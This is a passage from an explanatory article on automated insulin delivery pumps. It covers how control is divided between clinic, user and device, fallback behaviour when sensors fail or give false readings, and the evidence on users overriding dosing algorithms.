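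Someone who often walks after dinner could ask the clinic about using the "Higher" target in the evening. This would raise the glucose target by 10 mg/dL, whereas the temporary target on the 780G raises it by 40 or 50 mg/dL.

### What remains for the clinic

All the commercial systems require a prescription, so the clinic has a say in which system a patient uses and therefore in how authority is divided. After that, the clinic's influence depends on the device. On Control-IQ+ and twiist, clinicians can adjust basal rates and sensitivity factors, as they did with ordinary pumps, and automated delivery changes as a result. On Omnipod 5, those adjustments affect only the boluses that the user requests, and clinicians can influence overnight delivery only by changing the glucose target.

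With the iLet, the clinic mostly reviews the patient's habits. ADCES advises clinicians to look at how the person uses the device and avoid "overthinking the insulin delivery". If the sensor is connected less than 90% of the time, or if less than half of meal announcements are "Usual", they should ask why. If more than 30% are "Less", the person may be eating many snacks or be afraid of low glucose. The remedy is usually instruction, such as telling the patient to eat usual-sized meals four hours apart for a week so that the software can relearn the doses.

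The iLet's one remaining setting, the glucose target, still takes some judgment to use. For frequent lows, Beta Bionics first suggests raising the target. If that doesn't help, it suggests considering a lower target during the day, which a patient relying on common sense would probably not try. With a lower target, the iLet makes corrections sooner after a meal, which can leave less insulin active several hours later, when the lows occur.

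Beta Bionics asks whoever prescribes the iLet pump to accept the company's plan for high ketones, acids that build up when the body lacks insulin, or to write another. The plan covers when to replace the tubing, when to disconnect the pump and how much insulin to inject. The company says it asks for this because people whose pump chooses every dose may become less used to choosing doses themselves.

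On most of these pumps, the clinic can only advise on settings, and an adult who disagrees can change them at home. Unlike the *AIDCare* prototype, the 780G leaves the carbohydrate ratio unlocked. Its manual shows users how to change the ratio and the target from the pump's menus, and tells them to consult a clinician. The iLet manual warns users not to change settings without a clinician's guidance, but the pump's passcode is optional.

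Pump locks are mainly for caregivers. On the 780G, a parent can turn on a mode that keeps a child from giving a bolus or changing settings. Basal delivery and automatic corrections continue while the pump is locked. The child can still stop a bolus or suspend all insulin. Medtronic warns caregivers to keep watching the pump because a long suspension can lead to high glucose and a dangerous buildup of ketones.

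Manufacturers are still reducing what users have to enter. MiniMed's next algorithm, Vivera, needs only the user's total daily insulin to start, while the 780G first needs 48 hours in manual mode. Vivera also makes meal announcements optional and lets users set a glucose target as low as 90 mg/dL. Bellini reports that most of the 24 participants in the first human trial stayed at 100 mg/dL, and a few chose a higher target.

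## When does an insulin system hand control back, and what must the user do?

An automated insulin system leaves automated mode when it goes too long without sensor readings. Some systems also interrupt automation when the algorithm has given very little or very much insulin for hours, since that can mean the sensor is wrong. The user may then have to test a drop of blood with a meter (a fingerstick) and enter the result before automation resumes. On the first commercial hybrid system, the MiniMed 670G, users lost automation about four times a week by one count, and between a seventh and a third of users, depending on the study, stopped using it. Later systems hand control back less often, and several resume automation without user action.

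### The MiniMed 670G

The FDA approved Medtronic's 670G on September 28, 2016, at first for people aged 14 and over with type 1 diabetes, and it went on sale in 2017. Medtronic discontinued it in 2021 in favor of the 770G, which ran the same algorithm on newer hardware, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*.

The 670G's Auto Mode adjusted basal insulin every five minutes toward a fixed target of 120 mg/dL, which the user could raise temporarily to 150 for exercise. It gave no automatic boluses. Users dosed for meals themselves, and if their blood glucose was above 150 mg/dL, the pump could recommend a correction, which they could accept or decline.

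Innolitics' *MiniMed 670G System* reproduces FDA's safety summary, which said users had to calibrate the sensor with a fingerstick at least every 12 hours and recommended four calibrations a day. Users also had to base every dose they chose themselves on a fingerstick, because the sensor was not approved for that purpose, even though the algorithm used the same sensor's readings to adjust the basal dose all day. To start Auto Mode, the user needed a fingerstick result less than 12 minutes old.

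When the pump detected a problem, it first entered a fallback mode called Safe Basal, in which it delivered insulin at a constant rate calculated from past doses, regardless of the current sensor reading. According to Medtronic's *Safe Basal*, the pump entered this mode when it had received no sensor reading for more than five minutes, when it had been at its minimum delivery limit for two and a half hours or its maximum for four, or when the software detected that the sensor might be reading too low. It also did so when a fingerstick reading differed from the sensor reading by 35% or more. For example, if the sensor read 150 mg/dL, a fingerstick reading of 203 or above, or 97 or below, triggered Safe Basal.

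If the radio signal dropped out briefly, the user didn't have to do anything. Most other problems required a fingerstick, a calibration or both. If the problem wasn't resolved after 90 minutes in Safe Basal, the pump left Auto Mode and returned to the programmed basal rates.

If someone eats dinner at seven and forgets to bolus, glucose rises and the algorithm raises basal delivery to its maximum, which is too little to cover a meal. Around midnight, after four hours at the maximum, the pump sounds an alert for a fingerstick. If the person sleeps through it, automation ends 90 minutes later.

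### From the trial to the clinic

The trial that led to the 670G's approval had no control group. Instead, researchers compared participants' results before and during three months of use, in 30 adolescents and 94 adults. The review *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that time in range rose from 60% to 67% in the adolescents and from 69% to 74% in the adults, and that nobody had severe hypoglycemia or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of ketones.

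Clinics that prescribed the pump to ordinary patients had more trouble keeping them in Auto Mode. Researchers at Stanford enrolled 84 patients who started the 670G between May 2017 and May 2018, and obtained follow-up data on 79 of them, aged 9 to 61. Of the 68 with data from the first week, 67 had begun using Auto Mode. At least 22 of the 79 had stopped using it by three months, and 26 (33%) were not using it at 12 months.

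Sixteen of those 26 cited problems with the sensor. Three had trouble getting supplies, three were afraid of low glucose, two preferred injections, and two stopped because of sports. So most of them stopped using the system because of the work of keeping the sensor running, and few because they distrusted the doses.

Medtronic later modified the 670G to address concerns from a real-world study in which patients had stopped within months, Drug Delivery Business reported.

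Older participants used the automation more than younger ones in a US study of 276 children and adults, reported by the medical news site the limbic. Adults aged 26 to 49 used it 79% of the time and people aged 60 and over 85%, and both groups sustained this for a year. Children and young adults up to age 25 started at 71%, and their use declined. Within a year, 20% of participants stopped using the automation, and about two thirds of them were 25 or younger. Another 9% used it only intermittently.

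The same study found that using the automation 70.6% of the time was the threshold associated with the usual goal of 70% time in range. Of the people who reached the goal, 85% had used the automation at least that much, but so had about 42% of those who missed it. The threshold is a reasonable target for a clinic to suggest, but meeting it doesn't guarantee reaching the goal. The study also can't show how much of the benefit came from the automation, because people who did at least four fingersticks a day were more likely to stay in automated mode, and they may have looked after their diabetes better in other ways.

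*Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* reports that the time 71 children spent in Auto Mode fell from 78% after four weeks to 69% after three months and 63% after six months. Ten children eventually stopped using it. Their average glucose control at the start did not differ from that of the children who continued, so a clinic could not have used it to predict who would stop.

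Close support may reduce dropout. *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* followed children and adolescents who moved to the 670G straight from injections, and nobody dropped out in three months. However, those families had agreed to an intensive start, and at Stanford people continued to drop out after the third month.

### Who ended automation, and why

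Another group of researchers counted exits from Auto Mode in two weeks of pump data from each of 58 people, aged 7 to 63, who had used the 670G for three months. On average, they spent 85% of the time in Auto Mode and exited about four times a week. The data included no cause for 17% of the exits. Of the rest, 39% were due to sensor problems, 23% to high glucose, and 13% to insulin delivery staying too long at its maximum or minimum limit. Users turned Auto Mode off themselves in another 16%.

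That works out to users choosing to exit about once every two weeks and the device forcing nearly three exits a week. The study probably understates the problem, since it did not include people who had already abandoned the pump.

The 780G cut forced exits by more than four fifths compared with the 670G, while users chose to exit about as often. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* covers 4,120 users, who averaged 0.9 exits a week, of which the system started 0.4 and the users 0.5. The two groups of users were different and some of the 670G exits are unexplained, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from those differences alone.

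Forced and chosen exits are sometimes hard to tell apart. In a trial of the 780G's algorithm with a sensor that still needed calibration, *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* counted 1.2 exits per person per week. The two most common causes, at 0.3 a week each, were users turning the automation off and Safe Basal running out because nobody had calibrated the sensor. The pump initiated the Safe Basal exits, but a user who ignored the calibration prompt contributed to them. A user who turns automation off to stop the alarms is counted as choosing to exit, even though the alarms prompted the decision. About a quarter of exits came overnight, and adolescents had more of them than adults (1.6 a week against 1.1).

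The FLAIR trial compared the 670G with the newer algorithm in adolescents and young adults, the age group that had used the 670G least. With the newer algorithm, they spent more time in range and about the same time with low glucose, and received fewer alerts.

### How later systems changed the handover

Medtronic kept Safe Basal on the 780G but gave users more time to respond. The pump can deliver its constant rate for four hours before it switches to manual mode, according to MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard™ feature*. The extra time matters most when the user changes a sensor, which could use up the whole 90 minutes allowed on the 670G.

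The algorithm can now also stay at maximum or minimum delivery for longer. MiniMed's technical guide for the Flex, which runs the 780G's algorithm, gives a limit of seven hours at maximum delivery, up from four on the 670G. The limit at minimum delivery is three or six hours, depending on conditions, up from two and a half. After a full exit from automated delivery, the user still has to enter a fingerstick glucose reading to return to it.

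If the user suspends all insulin delivery for four hours or more, the Flex leaves automated mode. Once delivery resumes, the pump needs five hours to update its estimate of active insulin before automation can restart.

Omnipod 5 never sends the user to manual mode. After 20 minutes without readings, it enters a state called Automated: Limited, in which the Pod delivers a constant basal rate determined by the algorithm. It enters the same state if insulin has been suspended for a long time, and stays there until the user responds to an alarm to check blood glucose. After a long period at maximum delivery, the system prompts the user to check the sensor and find the cause of the high glucose, but automation continues.

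When glucose readings stop, Control-IQ+ and twiist return to the basal rates the clinic programmed, with no intermediate state. Automation resumes when readings return. CamAPS FX also falls back on the pump's programmed rate, according to a notice Pharmaco sent to users in New Zealand.

Programmed rates are a better fallback on some pumps than on others. Control-IQ+ and twiist adjust those rates all day, so a badly wrong rate is likely to affect everyday glucose readings noticeably. The 780G uses them only in manual mode. A 780G user who rarely leaves automated mode could go a year without finding out that the rates no longer meet their needs, and then depend on them during a sensor failure.

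The iLet has no programmed rates to fall back on. If it loses the sensor, it prompts the user to enter fingerstick results from time to time, and it calculates doses from those results and its stored data on the person's basal needs. Users can still announce meals. The iLet can run this way for up to 72 hours, after which it stops delivering insulin until a sensor is connected again. Until then, the user needs another way to take insulin. The screen shows recent daily totals for basal and meal insulin, which can help the user work out injection doses. ADCES tells iLet users to carry a blood glucose meter at all times and calls a backup plan "vital".

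### Two hours without a sensor

The table shows how each system responds if its sensor stops transmitting at 2:00 a.m. and starts again at 4:00. It uses Medtronic's rules for the 670G and mainly the ADCES chart for the others.

| System | Insulin during the gap | When readings return at 4:00 | If the gap continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G | Constant rate from about 2:05, programmed rates from about 3:35 | Manual mode until the user enters a fingerstick | Manual mode |
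| MiniMed 780G | Constant rate, no automatic boluses | Automation can resume, possibly after a fingerstick | Manual mode after four hours at the constant rate |
| Omnipod 5 | Constant rate from about 2:20 | Automation resumes by itself | Same constant rate |
| Control-IQ+ | Programmed rates from about 2:20, no automatic boluses | Automation resumes by itself | Programmed rates |
| twiist | Programmed rates within about half an hour | Automation resumes by itself | Programmed rates |
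| iLet | Calculated from fingersticks the user enters | Dosing from sensor readings resumes | No insulin after 72 hours |

If a person slept through the whole episode, Omnipod 5, Control-IQ+ and twiist would be in automated mode when they woke, and the 670G would be in manual mode. Only the iLet needs the user's help during the gap, so it depends on the prompts waking someone.

The harm from a signal gap depends on whether glucose was rising, falling or steady when the gap began. Suppose the person in the earlier examples, whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL for each unit of insulin, has a programmed basal rate of 1 unit an hour. If their glucose was steady at 200 mg/dL when the signal failed, the pump delivers the usual basal insulin without a correction, and their glucose stays high for two more hours, which does little harm.

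Now suppose glucose was 90 mg/dL and falling, and the algorithm had stopped basal delivery. At 2:20 a pump that returns to programmed rates starts delivering again. By 4:00 it has given about 1.7 units, enough to lower glucose by about 67 mg/dL compared with a pump that had stayed off. No low-glucose alarm can sound without readings to trigger it. MiniMed says it calculates the Flex's constant rate to keep the risk of low glucose small while readings are missing. That means accepting somewhat higher glucose in the first case to make the second safer.

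### When the sensor is wrong

A pump can easily detect when sensor readings stop, but plausible false readings are harder to detect, and automated insulin delivery continues on the basis of them.

FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2018), from a later review of the 670G's sensor, describes the risks of inaccurate readings. If the sensor reads too high, the pump may deliver too much insulin and fail to suspend when it should, which can lead to severe hypoglycemia. If it reads too low, the pump may deliver too little, and the high-glucose alerts won't sound, which can lead to ketoacidosis.

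With a modest sensor error, the loop holds glucose at the wrong level. If a sensor reads 60 mg/dL too low and the target is 110, the algorithm will hold the reading near 110 and the person's true glucose near 170. With a larger error, it may withhold insulin altogether. If a sensor is stuck at 65, the algorithm responds as it would to a persistent low, keeping basal delivery off while glucose and ketones rise. The person sees the same 65 on the screen and may eat sugar to treat it. Because a pump user has no long-acting insulin in reserve, the shortage becomes serious within hours.

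Some of the 670G's demands checked the sensor's accuracy, a purpose that counts of exits don't capture. Calibration compared the sensor with a blood glucose reading at least twice a day. The limit on time at minimum delivery was an indirect test, because if a pump has given almost no insulin for two and a half hours and the sensor reading is still low, the reading is suspect. FDA judged that a mistaken two-hour suspension was unlikely to cause significant ketosis, even in someone whose glucose was already high, so a check at two and a half hours came fairly early. The Flex allows three or six hours, which means fewer alarms but a later check. The ADCES chart lists missing data as the only reason Control-IQ+ and twiist return to manual mode automatically, so false readings alone would not trigger it.

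A sensor fault tested this weakness on a large scale in late 2025. On November 24, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give readings that were too low. It had found the fault in internal testing and traced it to manufacturing. About 3 million sensors were affected, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*. In February 2026, FDA put the recall in its most serious class (*Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*). By January 7, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide associated with the fault. An earlier count listed more than 700 injuries, about 60 of them in the United States, and no U.S. deaths.

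Regulators at first described the danger as people acting on false readings. FDA warned that people who saw a false low might eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. Its advice mentioned connected insulin devices only to explain where their users could find the sensor's serial number. New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe, gave a similar warning in *Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)* (2025) and did not mention pumps. Yet an automated pump can cut insulin without any decision by the user, and the Libre 3 Plus works with four of the five US systems in the July 2026 ADCES chart (all but the 780G). FDA's figures don't show how many of the injured people were using an automated pump.

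*Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue*, a Pinnacle Health notice to medical practices, relays a 2026 warning from New Zealand's health service that falsely low sensor readings could reduce insulin delivery on Ypso pumps running CamAPS. Glucose and ketones could become very high while the sensor still showed a low reading. The service had received reports of severe harm from the faulty sensors, including patients in intensive care with ketoacidosis. It began a national response, and telephone health services set out to contact about 1,800 users of the sensor.

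The telephone calls were necessary because some users had evidently not received or understood the first warning. In November, Medsafe had told health professionals that they did not need to contact patients, who would have received a message in the app. Suppliers had probably also sent out some faulty sensors after the recall. Automation may make app warnings easier to miss. According to ADCES, people who connect a Libre 3 Plus to one of the four US pumps can't use Abbott's own app with the sensor, so a warning sent only through that app would not reach them.

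At a conference in June 2026, Chris James, who heads Medsafe, asked how many people would dismiss an alert without reading it, and how many were not using the app at all (McBeth, 2026, *Connected devices lead Medsafe to rethink safety alerts*). He said that with sensors that feed insulin pumps, problems can become "very serious very quickly".

Sensors can also read too high. In 2024 Abbott warned that some Libre 3 sensors might do this and estimated that the fault would affect less than 1% of US users, according to *Abbott issues FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose monitor warning in the United States*.

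In either case, the remedy is a fingerstick whenever the sensor reading doesn't match how the person feels, and a ketone test when they are unwell. Pinnacle Health asked practices to remind patients of both. Someone who is asleep can do neither, and someone who has gone months without needing a fingerstick may no longer have test strips at home.

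## What do users do when they disagree with the insulin algorithm?

Users of automated insulin systems mostly accept the dose the device suggests. In two small studies, the typical user changed or bypassed about 2% to 11% of suggestions, though some did so far more often. Users who disagree may change the bolus, add another, adjust the glucose target, pause insulin or turn the automation off. If the device won't give the dose they want, some enter food they haven't eaten. It is hard to tell whether these actions improve their glucose, partly because those who intervene most tend to have better control to begin with.

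### Permitted overrides and workarounds

In a permitted override, the user uses a control that the manufacturer provides. Most systems let users edit a bolus or give an extra correction, and nearly all offer some choice of glucose target. In a workaround, the user gets a dose that the system would not otherwise deliver, usually by giving the algorithm false information.

The 780G may give less correction insulin than the user requests, or none. The user can then enter carbohydrate they won't eat, which users call "fake carbs", until the pump calculates the dose they want. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, describes this method and adds that the manufacturer doesn't recommend it. An iLet user can't enter grams but can announce a meal and not eat it. Users of either pump can also inject insulin with a pen, and the algorithm then has no record of the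 dose.

People who want less insulin have workarounds too. They can eat without telling the pump, or take the pump off.

Some people enter fake meals even when their system would let them change almost anything. In *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, an interview study of people using open-source systems, a woman who had used AndroidAPS for two years said that changing all her settings had not worked. She now raises her basal rates, takes correction doses, and if necessary adds a few fake carbs, and then "the Loop reacts a little more aggressively". Unlike editing a single bolus, entering a fake meal can also affect what the algorithm does over the next few hours.

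### How often people override

DeSalvo, Linde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes*, examined three months of Omnipod 5 data from 74 children and adolescents at a Texas hospital who had started the system within 90 days of diagnosis. The median rate of overriding the bolus calculator was 4% in children under 6, 2% from 6 to 11 and 3% from 12 to 17. Rates varied widely, and a quarter of users in the oldest group overrode the calculator at least 19% of the time. These newly diagnosed patients and their families had little experience to weigh against the calculator's advice, so the medians may be lower than those of users in general.

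In *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator*, 25 participants tried two versions of a bolus calculator, the second of which also used the sensor's glucose trend. The typical participant took 89% of boluses exactly as recommended with the first version and 91% with the second, so the added information made no clear difference to how often people accepted the calculator's advice.

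People change doses more often when someone asks them to review each one. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* tested an experimental system that detected meals by itself and recommended insulin for them. Participants and the clinical team discussed the recommendations, and one or the other adjusted the dose 54.5% of the time. The changes were small, averaging 0.35 units across participants, and only one was a reduction.

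Nurses who overrule an insulin algorithm tend to lower the dose. In *Glucose control in intensive care*, staff in two European units received 3,285 dose recommendations from a program and overruled 59, lowering the dose in 54 cases. Sometimes they did so just because they felt uneasy with the proposed rate. Many intensive care patients can't report the symptoms of low glucose, which may explain the caution. A person at home can feel low glucose coming on and eat something, and also has to live with the effects of high glucose.

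CamAPS FX lets users override its algorithm with Boost, which increases insulin, and Ease-off, which reduces it. The largest count of overrides is in *Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″* (Royston, Bergford and colleagues, 2024), which covers a year of data from 7,464 users. The median user turned on Boost 4.3 times a week for about 65 minutes at a time, and Ease-off 2.4 times a week for about 82 minutes. Parents of children aged 1 to 6 used both features most often, and young adults aged 18 to 22 used Boost least.

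Automation also removes some of the reasons to intervene. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* includes data on 812 people from before and after they turned on the automation. Afterwards, they gave themselves fewer boluses and less bolus insulin, while automatic corrections supplied about a quarter of all bolus insulin. According to *What happens when people dont bolus for extended periods of time*, about one in ten of 291,769 Control-IQ users had gone at least a week giving themselves few or no boluses.

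Invented meals are much harder to count because a pump records them as real ones, so the best evidence comes from asking users. For *Real-World Patient Experience of Long-Term Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Pump Use*, Wang, Malcolm and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 adults at a Canadian clinic who had used the 670G's Auto Mode for nine months on average. Most knew of ways to "trick" the pump, and almost all of those whose diabetes was already well controlled had tried at least one.

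### When the pump can cancel an extra dose

The person in the earlier example has a glucose of 200 mg/dL, a target of 110 and 1.5 units of insulin on board, and one unit lowers their glucose by 40. The device's suggested dose is 0.75 units, but the person wants the high reading gone and takes 2.25. With an ordinary pump, the extra 1.5 units would bring glucose down to about 50 instead of 110.

An automated pump can make up for the extra dose by withholding basal insulin. If this person's basal rate is 1 unit an hour, the algorithm can stop it for an hour and a half:

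1.5 extra units − (1 unit an hour × 1.5 hours) = 0

The person then receives the same total as if they had accepted the suggestion, but more of it at the start. The two-compartment formula for insulin on board gives a rough estimate of the difference, with k set at 1 per hour so that insulin acts most strongly an hour after delivery. If the pump stops basal insulin immediately, glucose is at most about 15 mg/dL lower than it would have been with the suggested dose, and the gap then closes. A drop of that size is harmless at these levels and close to what the person wanted.

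The pump may not stop basal insulin immediately, though, because an algorithm that predicts only 30 minutes ahead may not predict a low while glucose is still near 200 mg/dL. If the suspension starts an hour after the bolus, the largest gap roughly doubles, to 32 mg/dL. That is still safe for this person, but it might not be for someone who started at 130 mg/dL.

Repeated overrides are more dangerous. Suppose the reading has barely moved after half an hour and the person takes another 2.25 units. The total excess is then 3.75 units, and the pump would have to withhold basal insulin for three and three-quarter hours to offset it. Most of the bolus insulin will have acted before the suspension ends. Even if the suspension began with the first bolus, glucose would fall to about 60 mg/dL a little over three hours later. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes*, a review, calls such overcorrection a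 common contributor to lows. Overcorrection is a particular concern for people with glucose sensors, who see every fluctuation and receive alerts about it.

The pump also can't cancel an extra dose when it has no basal insulin left to withhold. It may already have stopped delivery because glucose was falling, or the person's basal rate may be very low. At 0.3 units an hour, the pump would have to withhold basal insulin for five hours to offset 1.5 extra units. If the extra insulin came from a pen, the algorithm can react only when the sensor shows glucose falling. Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System User Educational Resource Guide* warns that insulin the iLet has no record of can cause severe hypoglycemia.

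The algorithm can also cancel out a user's extra insulin when the user is right to take it. Suppose someone who is ill has a glucose of 200 mg/dL, a target of 110 and 1.5 units of insulin still active, and each unit lowers their glucose by only 20 mg/dL. They need (200 − 110) / 20 − 1.5 = 3 more units, so a dose of 2.25 is too small. If they take that dose, an algorithm that still assumes each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL will forecast a fall to 50 and may withhold basal insulin until the readings show otherwise.

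Researchers have tested how well a pump compensates for a bolus that is too large. In *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm*, adults spent 54 hours under supervision in a hotel, ate identical meals on different days, and once received 130% of the proper meal bolus. For a 6-unit bolus, that would be 1.8 extra units, slightly more than in the example. Ten of the 12 participants stayed above 70 mg/dL afterwards. There was no strenuous exercise, which would have made lows more likely. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* tells clinicians that closed loops can't mitigate excessive boluses for overestimated carbohydrate. The hotel results suggest this is too pessimistic for a moderate error, but the margin of safety is not wide, since two of the 12 participants went low after one meal.

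Some people on ordinary pumps take a larger meal bolus and then cut basal insulin, a method called a super bolus. *Super Bolus*, a randomized trial in 72 children and adolescents, tested the method with a meal that raises glucose quickly. The super bolus kept glucose in range for more of the time after eating than a normal bolus. It also caused more lows, mostly mild and near the end of the observation period, and the researchers suggested extending the basal suspension to as long as three hours. An automated pump could keep withholding insulin for as long as its forecast required, but the trial didn't test one.

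### How an invented meal misleads the algorithm

Suppose the same person instead gets the extra 1.5 units by entering 15 grams of carbohydrate, at one unit per 10 grams, so the bolus is again 2.25 units. A system whose forecast includes food, such as Loop or AndroidAPS, will expect the invented meal to raise glucose by 60 mg/dL, which exactly offsets the extra insulin. It therefore forecasts 110 mg/dL and sees no need to stop basal delivery, although the person is actually heading for 50. When the expected rise doesn't appear, the algorithm will revise its forecast and cut insulin, but later than it would have if the person had overridden the dose directly by the same amount, because the forecast would then have been correct from the start.

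ADCES tells 780G users not to enter fake carbs, because doing so increases the risk of low glucose and makes glucose more variable. The entries can also affect later days, because the pump estimates a person's needs from the total insulin it delivered. Someone who adds 4 units a day to a usual total of 40 could raise that estimate by up to 10%. That may be appropriate if they needed the insulin, but if they were only impatient with high readings after dinner, the pump may also dose more strongly at night. A clinician who reviews the records will also see meals that never happened, and could change the carbohydrate ratio because of them.

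A false meal announcement on the iLet can cause a much larger error, because the user doesn't choose the dose. For example, someone with a glucose of 180 mg/dL and the target set to "Usual" (120 mg/dL) might need 1.5 units to reach the target if no insulin is still active from earlier doses. If the iLet has learned to give them 6 units for lunch, and they announce a usual lunch but don't eat, they get all 6 units, enough to lower glucose by 240 mg/dL. Stopping basal insulin can offset only a small part of that in time, so the person will need sugar.

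The announcement may also make the initial dose for real lunches too small. If the iLet gives no more insulin in the four hours after the false lunch, it treats the 6 units as the full requirement and starts to move the lunch dose toward 75% of that, or 4.5 units. With this target, the iLet doesn't learn from an announcement made when glucose is above 200 mg/dL, but it still delivers the dose. Beta Bionics tells users never to treat a high reading this way. It also tells them not to announce a meal if they started eating more than 30 minutes ago, since the pump may already have responded to the food and the two doses would overlap.

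People who eat to prevent a low during exercise often don't enter the carbohydrate, because they don't want a bolus for it. The sensor still detects the rise in glucose, and the pump may respond with insulin. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement from European and international diabetes societies, warns that this can start a recurrent cycle of lows on the 780G. The pump's temporary target prevents this cycle by turning off automatic corrections, so using this permitted override makes it safer to leave the food unentered.

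### What the records show about results

Royston and colleagues concluded that Boost and Ease-off are safe. Boost raises the algorithm's estimate of insulin needs by about 35%, but the algorithm still controls delivery, adjusting insulin in response to glucose and using the same target. Users started Boost at an average glucose of 229 mg/dL. While it was on, the median user spent 0.0% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 2.1% when neither feature was in use.

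That comparison is weak evidence on whether Boost causes lows. A person who starts at 229 is unlikely to go below 70 within an hour, with or without extra insulin. The researchers also counted readings toward Boost only while the feature was on. Boost typically lasted 65 minutes, but rapid-acting insulin works for three to five hours, so most lows caused by Boost would have come after it ended and counted toward the comparison period.

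The figures for Ease-off have the opposite bias. Users spent 7.0% of the time below 70 mg/dL while it was on, more than three times the usual share. They had presumably turned it on because they expected to go low, and their glucose averaged 114 mg/dL when they started it. They spent 15% of the time above 180 mg/dL, against 25% with neither feature on, so there was no sign that reducing insulin had sent glucose very high.

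The evidence on severe events is more reassuring. Royston and colleagues reviewed reports of these events from all 15 countries where the app was available, checking whether either feature had been used before or during the event. They found one severe low with Boost on, which they attributed to an excessive correction the user had given by hand shortly before, although Boost was calling for more insulin at the time. They also found one case of ketoacidosis with Ease-off on, which they attributed to a failed infusion set.

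Bally, Thabit and colleagues (2017), in *Bolusing frequency and amount impacts glucose control during hybrid closed‐loop*, found that people with well-controlled diabetes gave themselves boluses more often than others and took more of their insulin that way. More bolusing was associated with more time in range but not with time below range. Most boluses are for meals, so this isn't evidence for overruling the calculator. The association may also arise because people who bolus often count carbohydrate more accurately or eat more regularly.

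None of these studies randomly assigned people to override or accept the suggestion. Random assignment would be the cleanest way to separate the effect of overriding from the habits of people who override.

### Why people intervene

Wang and colleagues interviewed 21 adults and found that their experiences of Auto Mode differed with their glucose control before automation, as measured by A1C, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months. People with the highest values, from 8.8% to 9.8%, tended to be very satisfied with Auto Mode and to trust it. Those below 7.5% had hoped to hand over the work of managing diabetes, but found it mentally and emotionally tiring to give up control to a pump that sometimes did worse than they would have. Workarounds were most common in this group, where nearly everyone had tried one.

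This makes sense because the 670G targeted a glucose level of 120 mg/dL for everyone, which was a large improvement for some users but worse than what others had already achieved. A simple comparison would therefore make overriding look better than it is, since the people who override would have had good results anyway.

Users also intervene for reasons other than distrust. *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use* reports interviews with 24 adults, adolescents and parents before they used a closed loop and again three months later. Most had not expected to want a say in its decisions. Once they trusted the system, they wanted to work with it by giving it information, such as a change in their routine or how hard they were exercising. In *Qualitative assessment of user experiences of a novel smart phone application*, four users of an insulin-dosing app had overridden its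 advice when they were active or snacking, and they said distrust was not the reason.

Quintal, Messier and colleagues (2020), in *A qualitative study exploring the perspectives of people*, found that prospective users were generally enthusiastic, but that their trust could depend on how well the system performed. *Exploring the Use of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Systems*, based on interviews with 14 users and 12 partners from an English pilot program, reports that trial and error helped people get past early difficulties. Users who overrule the pump to test it may be learning when they don't need to intervene.

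Hjortdahl, Årsand and Joakimsen interviewed five physically active 780G users in Norway for *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults* (2026). The users said the pump worked well when their routine was stable but caused trouble when it changed. One person moved to a more active job and had low blood glucose at least three or four times a day while the pump was still dosing for the old job. When users asked the health service for help, it told them to use manual mode until the pump adapted. Those who trained most days had trouble on rest days and sick days, when they needed more insulin than the pump would give. Another participant wanted to lower the glucose target during exercise, but the pump's temporary target only raises it.

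Several of them left automated mode in these situations, and some took the pump off to exercise. This worked during exercise but led to high glucose afterwards. Eating without entering the food also led to high glucose. One participant was willing to sign a document accepting responsibility if it let them make the pump deliver more insulin. Five well-educated people with fairly good glucose control can't represent all users, but they are the kind of users a locked bolus frustrates most.

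In comments on the T1D Exchange website, one user reported overriding the dose calculator every day because it counts only carbohydrate, while protein and fat also raise glucose. Another always took more than the suggested dose for high readings, having found that one sensitivity setting didn't fit every glucose level. These are anecdotes, but each user identified a real simplification in the standard formula.

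### Should users override?

ADCES advises against overriding the suggested bolus on Tandem pumps, Omnipod 5 and twiist. It says "there may be exceptions" but doesn't list any. For the iLet, it calls a hands-off approach necessary.

The advice is sound when the user has no information that the device lacks. In the example, a person who takes 2.25 units only because 200 looks too high is ignoring 1.5 units that the calculator has counted. If the suggested correction is regularly too small, changing the settings is safer than overriding the suggestion every day. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* summarizes data from more than 20,000 Control-IQ users, in which more aggressive settings were associated with more time in range and a smaller increase in lows. ADCES also suggests storing a separate profile on Tandem pumps for predictable changes such as the menstrual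 cycle or a long sporting event.

Users have the strongest case for overriding the algorithm when they know something the sensor can't yet detect. Someone about to exercise knows it before glucose starts to fall. Alcohol can keep the liver from releasing glucose, so a person who has been drinking may go low hours later while asleep. Illness raises insulin needs, and a high-fat meal or the days before a period can too. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* explains that algorithms often fall short in these cases because built-in safety limits cap how much insulin they can deliver. Users then have to correct by hand and risk taking too much insulin. McDermid (2022), in *Hybrid closed-loop system brings benefits even with lax bolusing*, reports that the researchers who found that Control-IQ helps people who rarely bolus still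 advocate user-initiated corrections "if necessary".

In most of these cases, changing the target or turning on a feature such as Boost is better than altering a single dose, because the algorithm may counteract the altered dose.

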